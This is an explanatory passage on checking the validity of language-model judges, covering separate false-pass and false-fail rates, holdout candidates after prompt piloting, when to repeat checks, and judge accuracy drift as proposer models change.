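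A validity check on a pass-or-fail judge needs separate error rates for wrong passes and wrong fails. The judge in Zhu's experiment was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts overall, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had left out and missed only 0.1% of the points they had included. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible first step.

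Chehbouni and colleagues also recommend piloting on a small set of random and difficult cases and disclosing every model and prompt tried. The final check then needs candidates that weren't used in the pilot. If a team tried ten useless prompts on the same 85 candidates, and the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would show a correlation of about 0.17 on average, by luck alone.

### When to repeat the check

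A validity result applies to one judge, one prompt and one kind of candidate. *LLJ Cards* asks teams whose systems keep changing how often they will re-evaluate the judge and when they will retire it, but it sets no interval. It makes more sense to repeat the check after a change than on a fixed date. Reasons to repeat it include a new judge model or prompt, a new model writing the proposals, a different benchmark, and a long search, which may have tuned the proposals to the judge.

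There is some evidence that changing the proposer can affect a judge's accuracy even if the judge stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models in three ways to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems. The training answers came from older, weaker models. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on answers from the stronger models raised accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges were all specially trained, so judges that rely only on a prompt may be affected differently.

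A team can avoid starting each validity check from scratch by always running a small random share of rejected proposals, which provides a steady supply of new outcomes. It can also have a new judge score old candidates whose outcomes it already has. Comparing both judges on the same candidates requires no new training runs and is usually more precise than comparing them on different ones. But if the team has published those outcomes, the new judge may have seen them in training, and only candidates that the team measured later would give a fair test.
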